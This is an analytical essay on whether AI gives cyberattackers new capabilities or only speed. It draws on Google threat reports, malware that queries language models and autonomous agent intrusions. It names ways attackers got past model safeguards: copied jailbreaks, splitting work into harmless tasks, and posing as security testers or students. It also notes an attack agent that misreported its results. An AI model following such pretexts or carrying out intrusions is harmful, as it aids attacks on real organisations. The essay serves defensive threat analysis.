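# Shane Huntley's view that AI gives attackers productivity gains, not new capabilities

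## What Huntley and Google have claimed

Shane Huntley is chief technology officer of Google's threat intelligence organisation, which tracks hackers and propagandists. He and his colleagues have held that generative AI (software that produces text, code, images or sound on request) makes these people faster without giving them new abilities. Google stated this most fully in a January 2025 report on how government-backed hackers were using Gemini, its AI assistant. The claim matters to anyone who defends a computer network. If AI only speeds up familiar attacks, familiar defences still work, provided they speed up too. Defenders have to prepare for something else if AI makes new kinds of attack possible or turns many more people into attackers.

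Huntley co-founded Google's Threat Analysis Group, or TAG. Google describes the group's job as detecting, analysing and disrupting serious and government-backed threats to the company and its users on *Shane Huntley*, an author page from his time as TAG's senior director. In 2022 Google bought Mandiant, a security firm known for investigating break-ins. It then combined its in-house security team with Mandiant's intelligence staff to form Google Threat Intelligence Group, or GTIG, according to SecurityBrief UK. The organisers of CYBERSEC, a security conference in Taiwan, listed Huntley under his present title in 2026 and credited him with 16 years of leading teams that do this work.

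GTIG's analysts follow particular groups for years, so he and GTIG can say with some authority what those groups do. They have less evidence about what an AI model could do for somebody they are not watching.

### The terms

A state-backed hacking group, which the security industry calls an advanced persistent threat (APT), spies or sabotages by computer for a government. An information operation is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to influence an online audience, for instance through a network of fake accounts. GTIG also follows criminals motivated by money. Many of them use ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.

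Analysts call the phases of an intrusion the attack lifecycle. The attacker researches a target, prepares tools, gets in, spreads through the network and then steals or destroys data. One common way in is phishing, a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Another is an exploit, which is code or a method that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. A flaw is a zero-day if the software's maker doesn't know about it or hasn't yet fixed it. Once the maker releases a fix, called a patch, users race to install it before attackers reach them. Malware is any harmful software.

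Gemini and its rivals run on large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. A chatbot answers questions for the user to act on, while an AI agent carries out a series of actions itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

A productivity gain means doing a task the attacker could already do, but faster, more cheaply or more often. A new capability is an ability that was missing before. Google seldom specifies who lacked it, and much of the later argument depends on that.

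### The January 2025 report

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* on January 29, 2025. Its analysts examined the requests that state-backed hacking groups and information operations sent to Gemini, and concluded that these users were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". The users mostly did research, fixed code, and wrote or translated text.

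Google has stated the finding with varying strength. In one passage it wrote that it saw no indications of attackers developing novel capabilities, which is a claim about the evidence. In another it wrote that they were not yet developing them. It also predicted that current LLMs "on their own are unlikely to enable breakthrough capabilities". This prediction is about the technology rather than its users, and it covers only breakthroughs, though an attacker can gain a new capability without one.

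Google also distinguished between attackers by skill. For skilled attackers, it compared generative AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, toolkits that professionals built to test defences and that intruders also use. For less skilled attackers, it described AI as a learning and productivity aid that helps them build tools and adopt existing techniques more quickly. The comparison with Metasploit is a significant concession, because that toolkit packages known exploits so that people who could not have written them can run them. Someone can call such a tool a productivity gain and still expect it to change who is able to attack.

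The report's most important caveat is the phrase "on their own", which limits the forecast to models without tools around them. Google added that new models and agentic systems were emerging daily, and that it expected threats to evolve as attackers adopted them. It also distinguished attackers who use an LLM to speed up their own campaign from those who instruct a model or an agent to take the harmful action, such as finding sensitive data and sending it out. The overwhelming majority of what GTIG had observed was the first kind, so the report had very little evidence about attackers running agents.

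No individual signed the report, which credits GTIG and the two teams inside it, Mandiant Intelligence and TAG. Huntley was already a senior director of GTIG in 2024, according to Nikkei Asia's *Google’s Approach to Security in the Age of AI*, which described a talk on how AI might help defenders. But there is no known comment by him on the report from the time it came out, so its statements should not be attributed to him. Lazzaro (2025), in *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks—yet*, quoted the report the next day but did not quote any named person at Google.

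### Joyce, then Huntley

Sandra Joyce, vice president of Google Threat Intelligence, restated the finding in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* on April 30, 2025, in a text adapted from a speech at the RSA Conference, a security trade event. Joyce (2025) wrote that attackers were making existing phases of an attack more efficient, not mounting "fundamentally new AI-driven attacks". She found much of the public discussion "overly alarmist".

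Joyce repeated the January phrase about novel capabilities, but most of her restatement concerns attack methods. A capability can be new to one attacker even if others already have it, while a method is new only if it was previously unknown to everyone. Her version is therefore narrower than the January one and easier to check, because a single attack of a kind never seen before would refute it.

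Huntley gave the interview behind Fortune India's *“AI is industrialising cybercrime”, says Google Threat Intelligence CTO* in May 2026. The fullest set of quotations is in The Mainstream's *AI-driven cyberattacks are becoming faster and harder to detect*, which appears to summarise the same conversation. Huntley called AI an "acceleration force" and described an arms race in which both attackers and defenders can "operate faster and at greater scale". He added that every type of attacker was trying to work out how to use AI. Jain (2026), in *AI is industrialising cybercrime*, reports him saying that ransomware and cybercrime had already become "very efficient and industrialised" and that AI was accelerating the trend. This differs from the headline, which attributes the industrialisation itself to AI.

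The Mainstream paraphrases GTIG, not Huntley, as saying that AI is not creating entirely new threats, only accelerating existing ones. In his quoted remarks, Huntley says that AI speeds attackers up, but never that it gives them nothing new. Calling the whole position "Huntley's view" is fair as a description of the organisation he helps to lead, but the claim that AI gives attackers nothing new is on record in Google's words and Joyce's.

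Huntley also sounds more alarmed than Google did in early 2025. Google then took reassurance from the view that AI was making attackers "faster", and said it was "not yet the game-changer" that some made it out to be. In his interview, Huntley described a productivity gain too, but he thought it could do more harm. "We don't have days to patch anymore," he said, and he expected defenders who work at human speed to lose to attackers who work at computer speed.

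By the time of the interview, Google's unsigned reports had already departed from the January finding. On November 5, 2025, Google (2025) announced that attackers had stopped using AI "just for productivity gains" and were deploying new AI-enabled malware. In a signed piece that accompanied the change, Joyce described the January finding as true up to its date and wrote that attackers had until then used Gemini "mostly" for productivity. In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again described productivity gains, this time in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. The autumn editions of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) went further, as their subtitles show. The September 8 edition was subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", and the November 16 edition was subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". No statement by Huntley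 about either edition has been found.

### What would count as new

The words "not yet" limit Google's claim to January 2025, when it was made. An attack in 2026 can show that the finding no longer holds, but it cannot show that Google misread the evidence at the time. Anyone who quotes the January sentence today as a description of AI is applying it beyond what it was meant to cover.

The claim also covers only the use of Gemini that GTIG observed, by groups it could recognise. Google says Gemini's safeguards held back content that would have enhanced attackers' abilities, so some of the missing capability may reflect refusals rather than the limits of the technology. Joyce reported in the same newsletter that Big Sleep, a project of two Google research teams, had used an LLM to find its first vulnerability in real software. Defenders were therefore already using an LLM for work that GTIG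 had not seen attackers do with Gemini, which hints that models could do more than attackers were using them for.

The word "new" can mean at least three things. An ability can be new to one attacker, who previously could not do something that others could. It can be new to all attackers, because nobody had the technique. Or it can be newly practical at scale, when people knew how to do something but lacked the labour to do it thousands of times.

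Criminals have had programs that steal the passwords saved in a web browser for many years. In a hypothetical case, an expert needs four hours to write one, and a novice cannot write one at all. With an AI assistant, the expert finishes in half an hour, and the novice has a working version by the end of the day. The expert's productivity has increased eightfold, while the novice has gained a new capability. But defenders have already dealt with this kind of program, so the capability is not new to them.

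Before AI, the novice could perhaps have bought a password-stealing program or copied a public one. If so, the novice could already steal passwords and lacked only the ability to write the tool. How much AI has added then depends on what the home-made version offers over the bought one. It may cost less, be easier to adapt, or spare the novice from having to trust another criminal.

If the expert wants a version fitted to each of 1,000 victims, the work takes 4,000 hours by hand, or about two years full-time, and hardly anyone would start. With AI, at half an hour each, it takes 500 hours, or about three months. The expert could already make any single version but didn't have time for the whole campaign. In this case, a large enough productivity gain amounts to a new capability.

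The value of speed also depends on the attacker. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told the Associated Press in May 2026 that criminals have some of the most to gain from it (Fortune, 2026). Government spies usually work slowly and quietly, but extortionists need to take the data before the victim notices, so saving a few hours can decide whether they succeed.

Of these meanings, the January report is weakest on capabilities that are new to an individual attacker. Its subjects were mainly state-backed teams who could already hack, and it largely left out beginners, for whom AI might matter most. Where Google did discuss less skilled attackers, it wrote of them doing things "more quickly", which assumes they could already do them. Google has since conceded part of this point. In April 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported Google's warning that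 AI was lowering the technical threshold for attackers. By September, the headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) put the same concession more strongly.

Huntley's phrase "greater scale" best fits attacks that were already possible but have only now become practical. His remark about patching suggests he thinks the productivity gains are already large enough to change whether attackers or defenders win.

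The denial has lasted longest for techniques new to all attackers. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, published on November 16, 2026, announced a new period in its title. Yet the next day, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quoted Hultquist as saying that "for the most part" attackers were "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

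## What hackers and propagandists asked AI systems to do

Google based its January 2025 finding on prompts, the requests that known attackers typed into Gemini. Investigators of a break-in usually have only what the attacker left behind on the victim's network. An AI company can also see what the attacker was trying to do before the break-in, often in the attacker's own words.

### How Google did the study

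GTIG started with groups it already tracked. It matched the technical traces it recognises them by, such as the servers they use, to activity on Google's own services. Google then used both analysts and an LLM to examine these groups' prompts. The study covered the Gemini web application, and a Google spokesperson said it ran over the course of 2024, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*.

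Hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. China backed more than 20 of the groups, Iran more than 10, North Korea nine and Russia three. SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* put the total across all countries at more than 40. The Iranian groups were the heaviest users, and one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of their use.

Google published no totals for prompts or accounts, so 30% could mean dozens of requests or thousands. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), a paper that also draws on Google's threat data, analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. That gives some idea of the scale, but the January sample may have been a different size.

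### Requests from hacking groups

Many of the prompts would have looked ordinary coming from anyone else. Google compared the Chinese groups' use to that of an IT administrator trying to streamline, troubleshoot or automate routine tasks, although the groups were working on other people's networks.

The groups asked for help in every phase of the attack lifecycle. To research targets, Chinese groups asked about the US military and American IT companies. They also tried to identify the web domains of targets, mostly government agencies, in eight countries. North Korean groups asked about companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries. Some of those questions were about organisations that the group asking had already tried to break into.

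The groups often started from existing code when they prepared tools. A Russian group wanted help rewriting public malware in another programming language and adding encryption to existing code. A North Korean group repeatedly asked for code to record from a webcam, which Google's analysts thought might show frustration with Gemini's answers.

APT42, which specialises in phishing, used Gemini to look up individual defence experts, tailor material to a US defence organisation and translate text into fluent English. But most of its effort went into researching publicly known software flaws, and it once simply asked for a list of critical ones from 2023. It also asked for help preparing training material on how offensive teams can use AI, so it was planning to use AI for more than occasional questions.

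Once inside a network, attackers need to reach other machines undetected. Chinese groups asked how to install an Outlook add-on silently on every computer and how to manage the system that controls an organisation's user accounts.

North Korean groups also used Gemini to look for work. They drafted cover letters, researched average salaries and asked about jobs on LinkedIn. Google linked this to a scheme in which thousands of North Koreans take jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send their wages to the regime. An applicant who cannot write convincing English may not get the job without help, so for that person the help is closer to a new capability than to a productivity gain.

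### Refusals and ready-made tools

The attackers put little effort into getting past Gemini's safeguards. Some copied jailbreaks (prompts worded to make a model ignore its safety rules) from public websites and added their own request at the end. Others rephrased a refused request or sent it again. One group asked for a program that knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic, and abandoned the session when Gemini refused. Google reported that all of these attempts failed.

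An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, though, if each part of the job looks harmless. Gemini gave one North Korean group short pieces of code to check whether a program was running in a test environment. Malware makes such checks to hide its behaviour from analysts. Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, told TechTarget that attackers had a "huge breadth of opportunity" to generate useful code without breaking a model's rules. She compared this to how professional security testers save time with open-source software.

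The prompts also suggest that Google's comparison with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike holds only in part. Like Metasploit users, the attackers were building on other people's work. They adapted public malware and asked for help with Impacket, a free toolkit for working with network protocols. But Metasploit comes with working exploits, while in the 2024 cases Google described, Gemini mostly supplied explanations, translations and short pieces of code, largely to help these groups use tools they already had.

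### Requests from propagandists

Google studied information operations in the same way and found eight groups linked to Iran, four linked to Russia and three linked to China. The Iranian groups sent three quarters of all the prompts.

Much of the Iranian groups' work with Gemini was editing and translation. They had it translate news-like articles, explain particular phrases in context, and rewrite text to sound like a native English speaker's. They asked for catchy headlines and hashtags in English and Farsi, and for text that would rank well in search engines. Russian groups also asked for article titles rewritten to attract attention, and they researched tools for building their own chatbots. To support false identities, a Chinese-linked group had Gemini write a profile of a media company, and an Iranian group asked for a logo.

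The pro-China group DRAGONBRIDGE, the most prolific that Google tracks, accounted for about three quarters of the Chinese-linked use. Most of its prompts were general research. It had already been experimenting with other AI tools, and by 2022 it was posting YouTube videos with AI-generated news presenters. It kept using AI video through 2024, but Google found that this had not significantly raised engagement from real viewers.

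This is the closest the January study comes to measuring whether AI helped anyone succeed, but the evidence is weak. Google published no viewing figures. It also deleted the channels as soon as it discovered them, which would have kept audiences small even if the videos were good.

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) reported that the company's services had not significantly increased the audience of the covert campaigns it had shut down. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, gave a plausible explanation. He said AI helped with volume and translation but did not solve the main problem of distribution. Propagandists still have to get the material in front of people in a way that seems credible, he told reporters for a story carried by Michigan Public (2024).

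Propagandists have since asked for help with distribution too. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms.

### Two campaigns that reached the press

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had done much better, one Russian and one Iranian. Both hid behind people or organisations that looked independent.

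The Russian operators controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees seem to have written much of the centre's published material. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. In Bolivia, for instance, a fake recording had a water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off La Paz's supply. The government denied this, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

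OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign its first 5, but AI may have had little to do with that score. The operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish member of the European Parliament responded publicly, which led to the high rating, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Propagandists could impersonate officials long before chatbots existed. NPR also reported that the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and took credit for events they had not caused.

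The Iranian campaign allows a more direct comparison, because the same operators used the same AI for two kinds of work. They polished long articles and wrote pitches to editors under seven invented journalists' names. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The articles had the advantage of the outlets' existing readers, which fits Nimmo's argument about distribution. But Johnson noted that the articles often drew little reaction.

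OpenAI judged that the two campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, agreed about the Russians but not entirely about the Iranians. He told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians because it gave them English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought such an operation would have "struggled a lot more" with that a few years earlier. If he is right, AI gave this group something close to a new capability, although any propagandist with a fluent English writer already had it.

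### Why the prompts supported Google's claim

GTIG told TechTarget that the state-backed groups using Gemini in 2024 were researching techniques that other people had already published. Those who looked into software flaws concentrated on publicly reported ones. A Chinese group made a more ambitious request, for help taking apart a security product to see how it worked, but did not succeed. If Gemini had been giving these hackers new capabilities, its records should have shown them asking for, and getting, something they could not find elsewhere.

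Others had reached similar conclusions. According to SC Media, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in 2024 that state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were using ChatGPT in a limited and experimental way. Sergey Shykevich of the security firm Check Point told TechTarget that attackers were mainly using AI to streamline daily work, and that his company had not seen it produce sophisticated or new malware.

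Microsoft and OpenAI, like Google, drew on the use of an AI service, so their evidence has many of the same gaps. Check Point and SentinelOne's agreement with Huntley is more persuasive because they sell protection against attacks and would have had more to gain from an alarming answer.

### Limits of the evidence

Attackers don't use only one company's products, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different points in an operation. Google had signs of this in January 2025, when it reported that the North Korean group APT43 was using several publicly available LLM tools for unclear purposes. A set of harmless-looking Gemini prompts could be part of a more serious project.

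The study can show that Gemini withheld certain help, but not that the attackers went without it. After Gemini refused to write a program for the group that wanted to flood websites, Google could not tell whether the group got the program from another model, wrote it by hand or dropped the idea. Criminals were already advertising chatbots without safety rules on underground forums in 2023 and 2024.

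The study left out beginners, and it would also have missed any skilled group that hid its traces well. This may explain the low Russian numbers. Google suggested that Russian hackers might be avoiding Western platforms for fear of monitoring, using Russian or locally run models, or preferring another Western LLM. If caution is the reason, the study missed some of the most careful attackers, whose use of AI may have been more advanced than what Google saw.

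Google sells both Gemini and security services, so it had a commercial interest in concluding that attackers find AI useful but not transformative. On the day the report came out, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that "the defenders are still ahead -- for now" and called for government policies to help American companies keep their lead in AI, TechTarget reported. That same week, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model had unsettled American AI firms. None of this makes the finding wrong, and Google later published much more worrying findings. But outsiders could not check this one, because Google released selected examples and not the prompts themselves.

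The study's most serious gap is that it hardly measured results. A prompt for a phishing email doesn't show whether the email fooled anyone. Google also didn't measure the productivity gains it reported. It gave no figures for hours saved or for attacks launched with and without AI, so it inferred that AI lets attackers "move faster and at higher volume" from the kinds of help they asked for. The inference is reasonable, since people seldom keep using a tool that wastes their time. But the size of the gain is unknown, and defenders would be in a very different position if it were tenfold rather than 10%.

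## What attacks in the field have shown

Google's reports after January 2025 draw on prompts, malware its analysts took apart, servers attackers left open to the internet, and break-ins Mandiant investigated. This evidence comes closer than prompts alone to showing whether attacks worked. It also makes it easier to ask whether each finding is new to one attacker, new to all attackers, or only newly practical at scale.

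### Malware that calls a language model

In November 2025, Google announced that attackers no longer used AI "just for productivity gains". Its main evidence was five malicious programs that each used AI in a new way, such as contacting a language model while running. Google had seen three of them in real operations and classed the other two as experimental.

PROMPTFLUX, one of the experimental programs, requested rewritten versions of its own code from Gemini. Antivirus software recognises malware partly by comparing it with known samples, and the rewritten code would look different. One variant requested a complete rewrite every hour. But its developer had switched off the function that would have made the program update itself, and Google found that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device or a network. Using a language model to change a program's appearance was new, but malware writers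 have been making programs that alter themselves since about 1990, using rules built into the program.

PROMPTSTEAL did reach victims when APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used it against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen query an LLM in a live operation. The program posed as an image generator. In the background, it sent prepared requests to Qwen, a Chinese model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. Qwen returned commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents, and PROMPTSTEAL ran the commands without checking them.

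A competent programmer could have put similar commands straight into the program. Leaving them out probably makes the malware harder to recognise, but it also makes the theft depend on an outside service that can cut off access. Whether PROMPTSTEAL refutes Joyce's April 2025 statement about "fundamentally new AI-driven attacks" depends on whether a new way of producing commands is fundamental. Victims seem to have little reason to think so, since they lost the same kinds of documents that spies have stolen for decades.

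Google's less publicised cases are better evidence of AI giving an attacker abilities that were new to that attacker. The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros had relied on public tools but was now developing its own malware, using Gemini to help with the research. Google called the change "an evolution in the group's capability". When Gemini refused some requests, the group posed as a student working on a university project. It also pasted in a script containing its control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its campaign.

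A suspected Chinese group used Gemini to work with cloud systems it did not know well. Google counted this as a productivity gain rather than a novel capability. But if the group could not have attacked those systems without help, it gained a capability, just as a novice does when using AI to write a first piece of malware.

### Anthropic's espionage case

Later that month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a much more automated operation. It had detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, a programming agent, against about 30 organisations. To get around Claude's safeguards, the operators broke the work into harmless-looking tasks and claimed to be testing defences for a security firm.

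Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers broke into only a small number of the targets.

GTG-1002 clearly instructed a model to take the harmful action itself, which Google had hardly seen by January 2025. Its methods were more familiar, as the agent used mostly standard security-testing tools, but the campaign needed unusually little human labour. If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. That is an upper estimate, because people also have to check the agent's output. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret.

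Outside researchers had good reasons to doubt Anthropic's account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would have let other firms look for the same attackers. It also corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted, because an agent can carry out nearly all the steps in an intrusion while a person makes the few choices that determine whether it succeeds.

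### The first zero-day linked to AI

In February 2026 Google wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". This denial was narrower than the one from January 2025, and the report had better evidence that AI use led to real attacks. One unidentified group used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account details, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts.

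Three months later, Google announced the first zero-day exploit it believed someone had developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups were planning to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering computers. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack.

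The exploit worked only for attackers who had a valid username and password for the copy of the tool they were targeting. Criminals can steal or buy these.

Google inferred the use of AI from the script, which was full of textbook-style explanations and included a severity rating that the model had made up. Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit. It did not believe that the model was Gemini, and CyberScoop reported that Google had also ruled out Anthropic's Mythos. The script's style is good evidence about who wrote it but weaker evidence about who found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

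The flaw gives some support to Google's view. The developer had written an exception into the login check that contradicted the check's purpose. Many automated testing tools look for crashes or mishandled input, and this flaw caused neither. Google argued that LLMs are good at finding such flaws because they can work out what a developer intended and notice where the code doesn't match. If so, AI can help attackers find flaws that older tools miss, although a skilled person reading the code could find them too.

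Criminals used zero-days before this one. Google found that criminal use of zero-days in 2025 equalled the previous high. That year, for the first time, it also attributed more zero-days to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups, so access was already spreading through sales. For these criminals, AI may have replaced a purchase or the work of a specialist. Google did not describe their skills or contacts, so it is unclear whether AI gave them something they could not have obtained otherwise.

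The same report gives a clearer example of AI making a capability practical at scale. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". The productivity gain was large enough to change what the group could do.

Malware that calls a model had also progressed. PROMPTSPY, which is Android malware, sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen. The model returns the next tap or swipe, and the malware performs it. Unlike PROMPTSTEAL, which worked from prepared requests, PROMPTSPY can respond to whatever appears on the phone. Criminals have long controlled infected phones remotely, but a person has usually had to do the tapping.

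Propagandists had made less progress. Google again found no breakthrough capabilities among them. They had used Gemini to make articles and other material, but Google had not found any of it in circulation.

### From assistants to agents

The September 2026 report described an attacker who delegated much of a credential theft to AI agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a group of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents scanned for weaknesses, collected passwords and fixed their own errors. They compromised thousands of credentials, and the whole operation took less than six hours. CyberInsider reported that Google saw no new hacking technique and considered the agents' speed and independence the important part.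 Google also had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system to both discover zero-days and exploit them against real targets.

On October 30, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described a "new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". ARTEX is a free AI agent system for penetration testing, in which professionals attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against targets including banks, government bodies, hospitals and energy companies.

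Google's old comparison with Metasploit fits ARTEX much better than it fitted Gemini in 2024. Metasploit's user still has to choose an exploit and decide what to do next. Markovic (2026) explained in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the new systems can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics according to the target's response. They therefore provide a tester's tools and also some of the tester's judgement, which is what beginners lack most.

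### The November 2026 report

The main evidence for the "significant threshold" that Google announced in November 2026 was a server an attacker had left exposed. The server hosted exploit_agent, a system of several AI agents connected to commercial models and to models the attacker ran locally. Comments in Russian were a clue to who had built it, but Google did not name a group or a government. Data from victims suggested that the attacker was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

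The system exploited the delay between a patch's release and its installation. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so comparing the old and new code can reveal the flaw. exploit_agent made this comparison continuously for popular web applications. When a patch appeared, it identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it against sites that might not have updated yet.

Google said that attackers had automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop for the first time". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, went further and described an attack with no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion. Google's quoted words cover only finding a flaw and using it to get in, after which an attacker usually moves through the network and takes data. The server also held stolen data and scripts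 for guessing passwords, exploring networks and keeping access to hacked websites, but their presence on the same machine does not establish that the agents did all the work. A person also had to set the system up and connect it to the models, and it was labeled a "pilot" in one of its files.

Google was more cautious about the other agent systems it had seen. Google said attackers used them to automate "discrete phases and specific operational tasks", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*. It also found one Chinese group still building its own system, probably for espionage.

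Some of Google's caveats also partly support the old view. It wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers still using stolen passwords and unpatched systems. Markovic reported that the agent systems "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Many of their outputs are also useless. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, patched two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

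exploit_agent also falls short of what Google had said in September it had not seen. It worked from flaws that somebody had already found and fixed, while the September statement concerned zero-days. Experts have compared patches in this way for many years, so the method was not new to all attackers.

But an expert has to choose which patches deserve the effort, while exploit_agent could monitor many programs continuously. Monitoring at this scale is newly practical, and it undermines a defence that depended on attackers being slow. Huntley's remark in May about patching describes the problem well. A website owner who used to be safe patching within a week may now be too late, even though the flaw and the method of attack are familiar.

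### How much people still do

Other firms' evidence suggests exploit_agent was unusual. Microsoft reported in April 2026 that people still steered most attacks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later described a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran an agent powered by DeepSeek and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram. The agent looked for targets, obtained exploit tools and started attacks by itself, but the damage Unit 42 could confirm came from exploitation the attacker did by hand.

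That case shows that an agent can launch many attacks without supervision and still achieve less than the person running it. In Google's September case, however, the agents did collect thousands of credentials. The type of task may explain the difference. Collecting exposed passwords is repetitive, and a program can easily tell whether a password works. Breaking into a well-defended system requires more choices and gives less clear feedback.

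CrowdStrike, another security company, reported an 89% rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI. The count of such attacks goes up whenever an established group starts using AI, even if the group attacks no more often than before. The rise therefore shows that AI use is spreading among attackers, but it doesn't measure how many of the attacks needed AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, cautioned that most cases involved known methods, so CrowdStrike's figure is compatible with Google's original claim.

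### The figures Huntley cited

In his May 2026 interview, Huntley pointed to changes in how attackers get in. Phishing had fallen from 22% of cases to 6%, and exploits accounted for about a third of cases in the Asia-Pacific region. Mandiant's annual *M-Trends* reports give little support for the idea that AI was helping attackers replace trickery with technical attacks. The reports cover the break-ins that Mandiant investigates and can trace to a starting point.

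| Year of the break-ins | Phishing | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 22% | 32% |
| 2023 | 17% | 38% |
| 2024 | 14% | 33% |
| 2025 | 6% (email only) | 32% |

These are worldwide figures, and they match the fall in phishing that Huntley described. But the fall took three years and was well under way in 2023, when attackers were only beginning to try chatbots. AI should also have pushed the number up, because writing convincing messages is one of attackers' most common uses for it. The number fell partly because criminals moved to the telephone. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access, made up 11% of cases in 2025.

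Worldwide, exploits started about a third of the break-ins in both 2022 and 2025. The share Huntley gave for Asia-Pacific is close to that, so it doesn't indicate a recent change. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

Percentages can fail to show a rise in the number of attacks, because if AI doubled every kind of attack, each kind would keep the same share. Mandiant's figures also cover only break-ins serious enough for a victim to call in investigators, and they end before most of the agent attacks that Google reported in 2026.

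Google's monthly counts of exploited zero-days are more recent, and their rise looks more like an effect of AI. They averaged eight in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026, then jumped to 22 in August, according to Otto. The timing fits the spread of AI tools for finding flaws. But August is a single month, and a count of exploited flaws does not show how attackers found them. Some of the increase could also come from defenders getting better at noticing attacks, perhaps with AI.

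## What controlled tests and cost arguments show

Break-ins show only what attackers have done with AI so far. To study what attackers could do if they used it well, researchers have a model attack a target they control and record how far it gets.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, researchers hide a piece of text in a deliberately flawed system and see whether the model can retrieve it. Each challenge isolates a few skills, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to combine many steps and recover from its mistakes. Researchers can also ask a model to find unknown flaws in real software. This test comes closest to what attackers want, but a failure is hard to interpret because there may have been nothing to find.

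Early results fitted Google's claim. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved 11 of 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hardest. The model often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations on an approach that had failed. It succeeded 40% of the time on tasks such as avoiding detection, but only about 6% of the time at exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale. The test results made the January finding more credible because they suggested that attackers weren't simply failing to ask Gemini for the right things. But the model could issue only 30 commands per challenge, which may have lowered its score.

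### Claude Mythos and the Astra models

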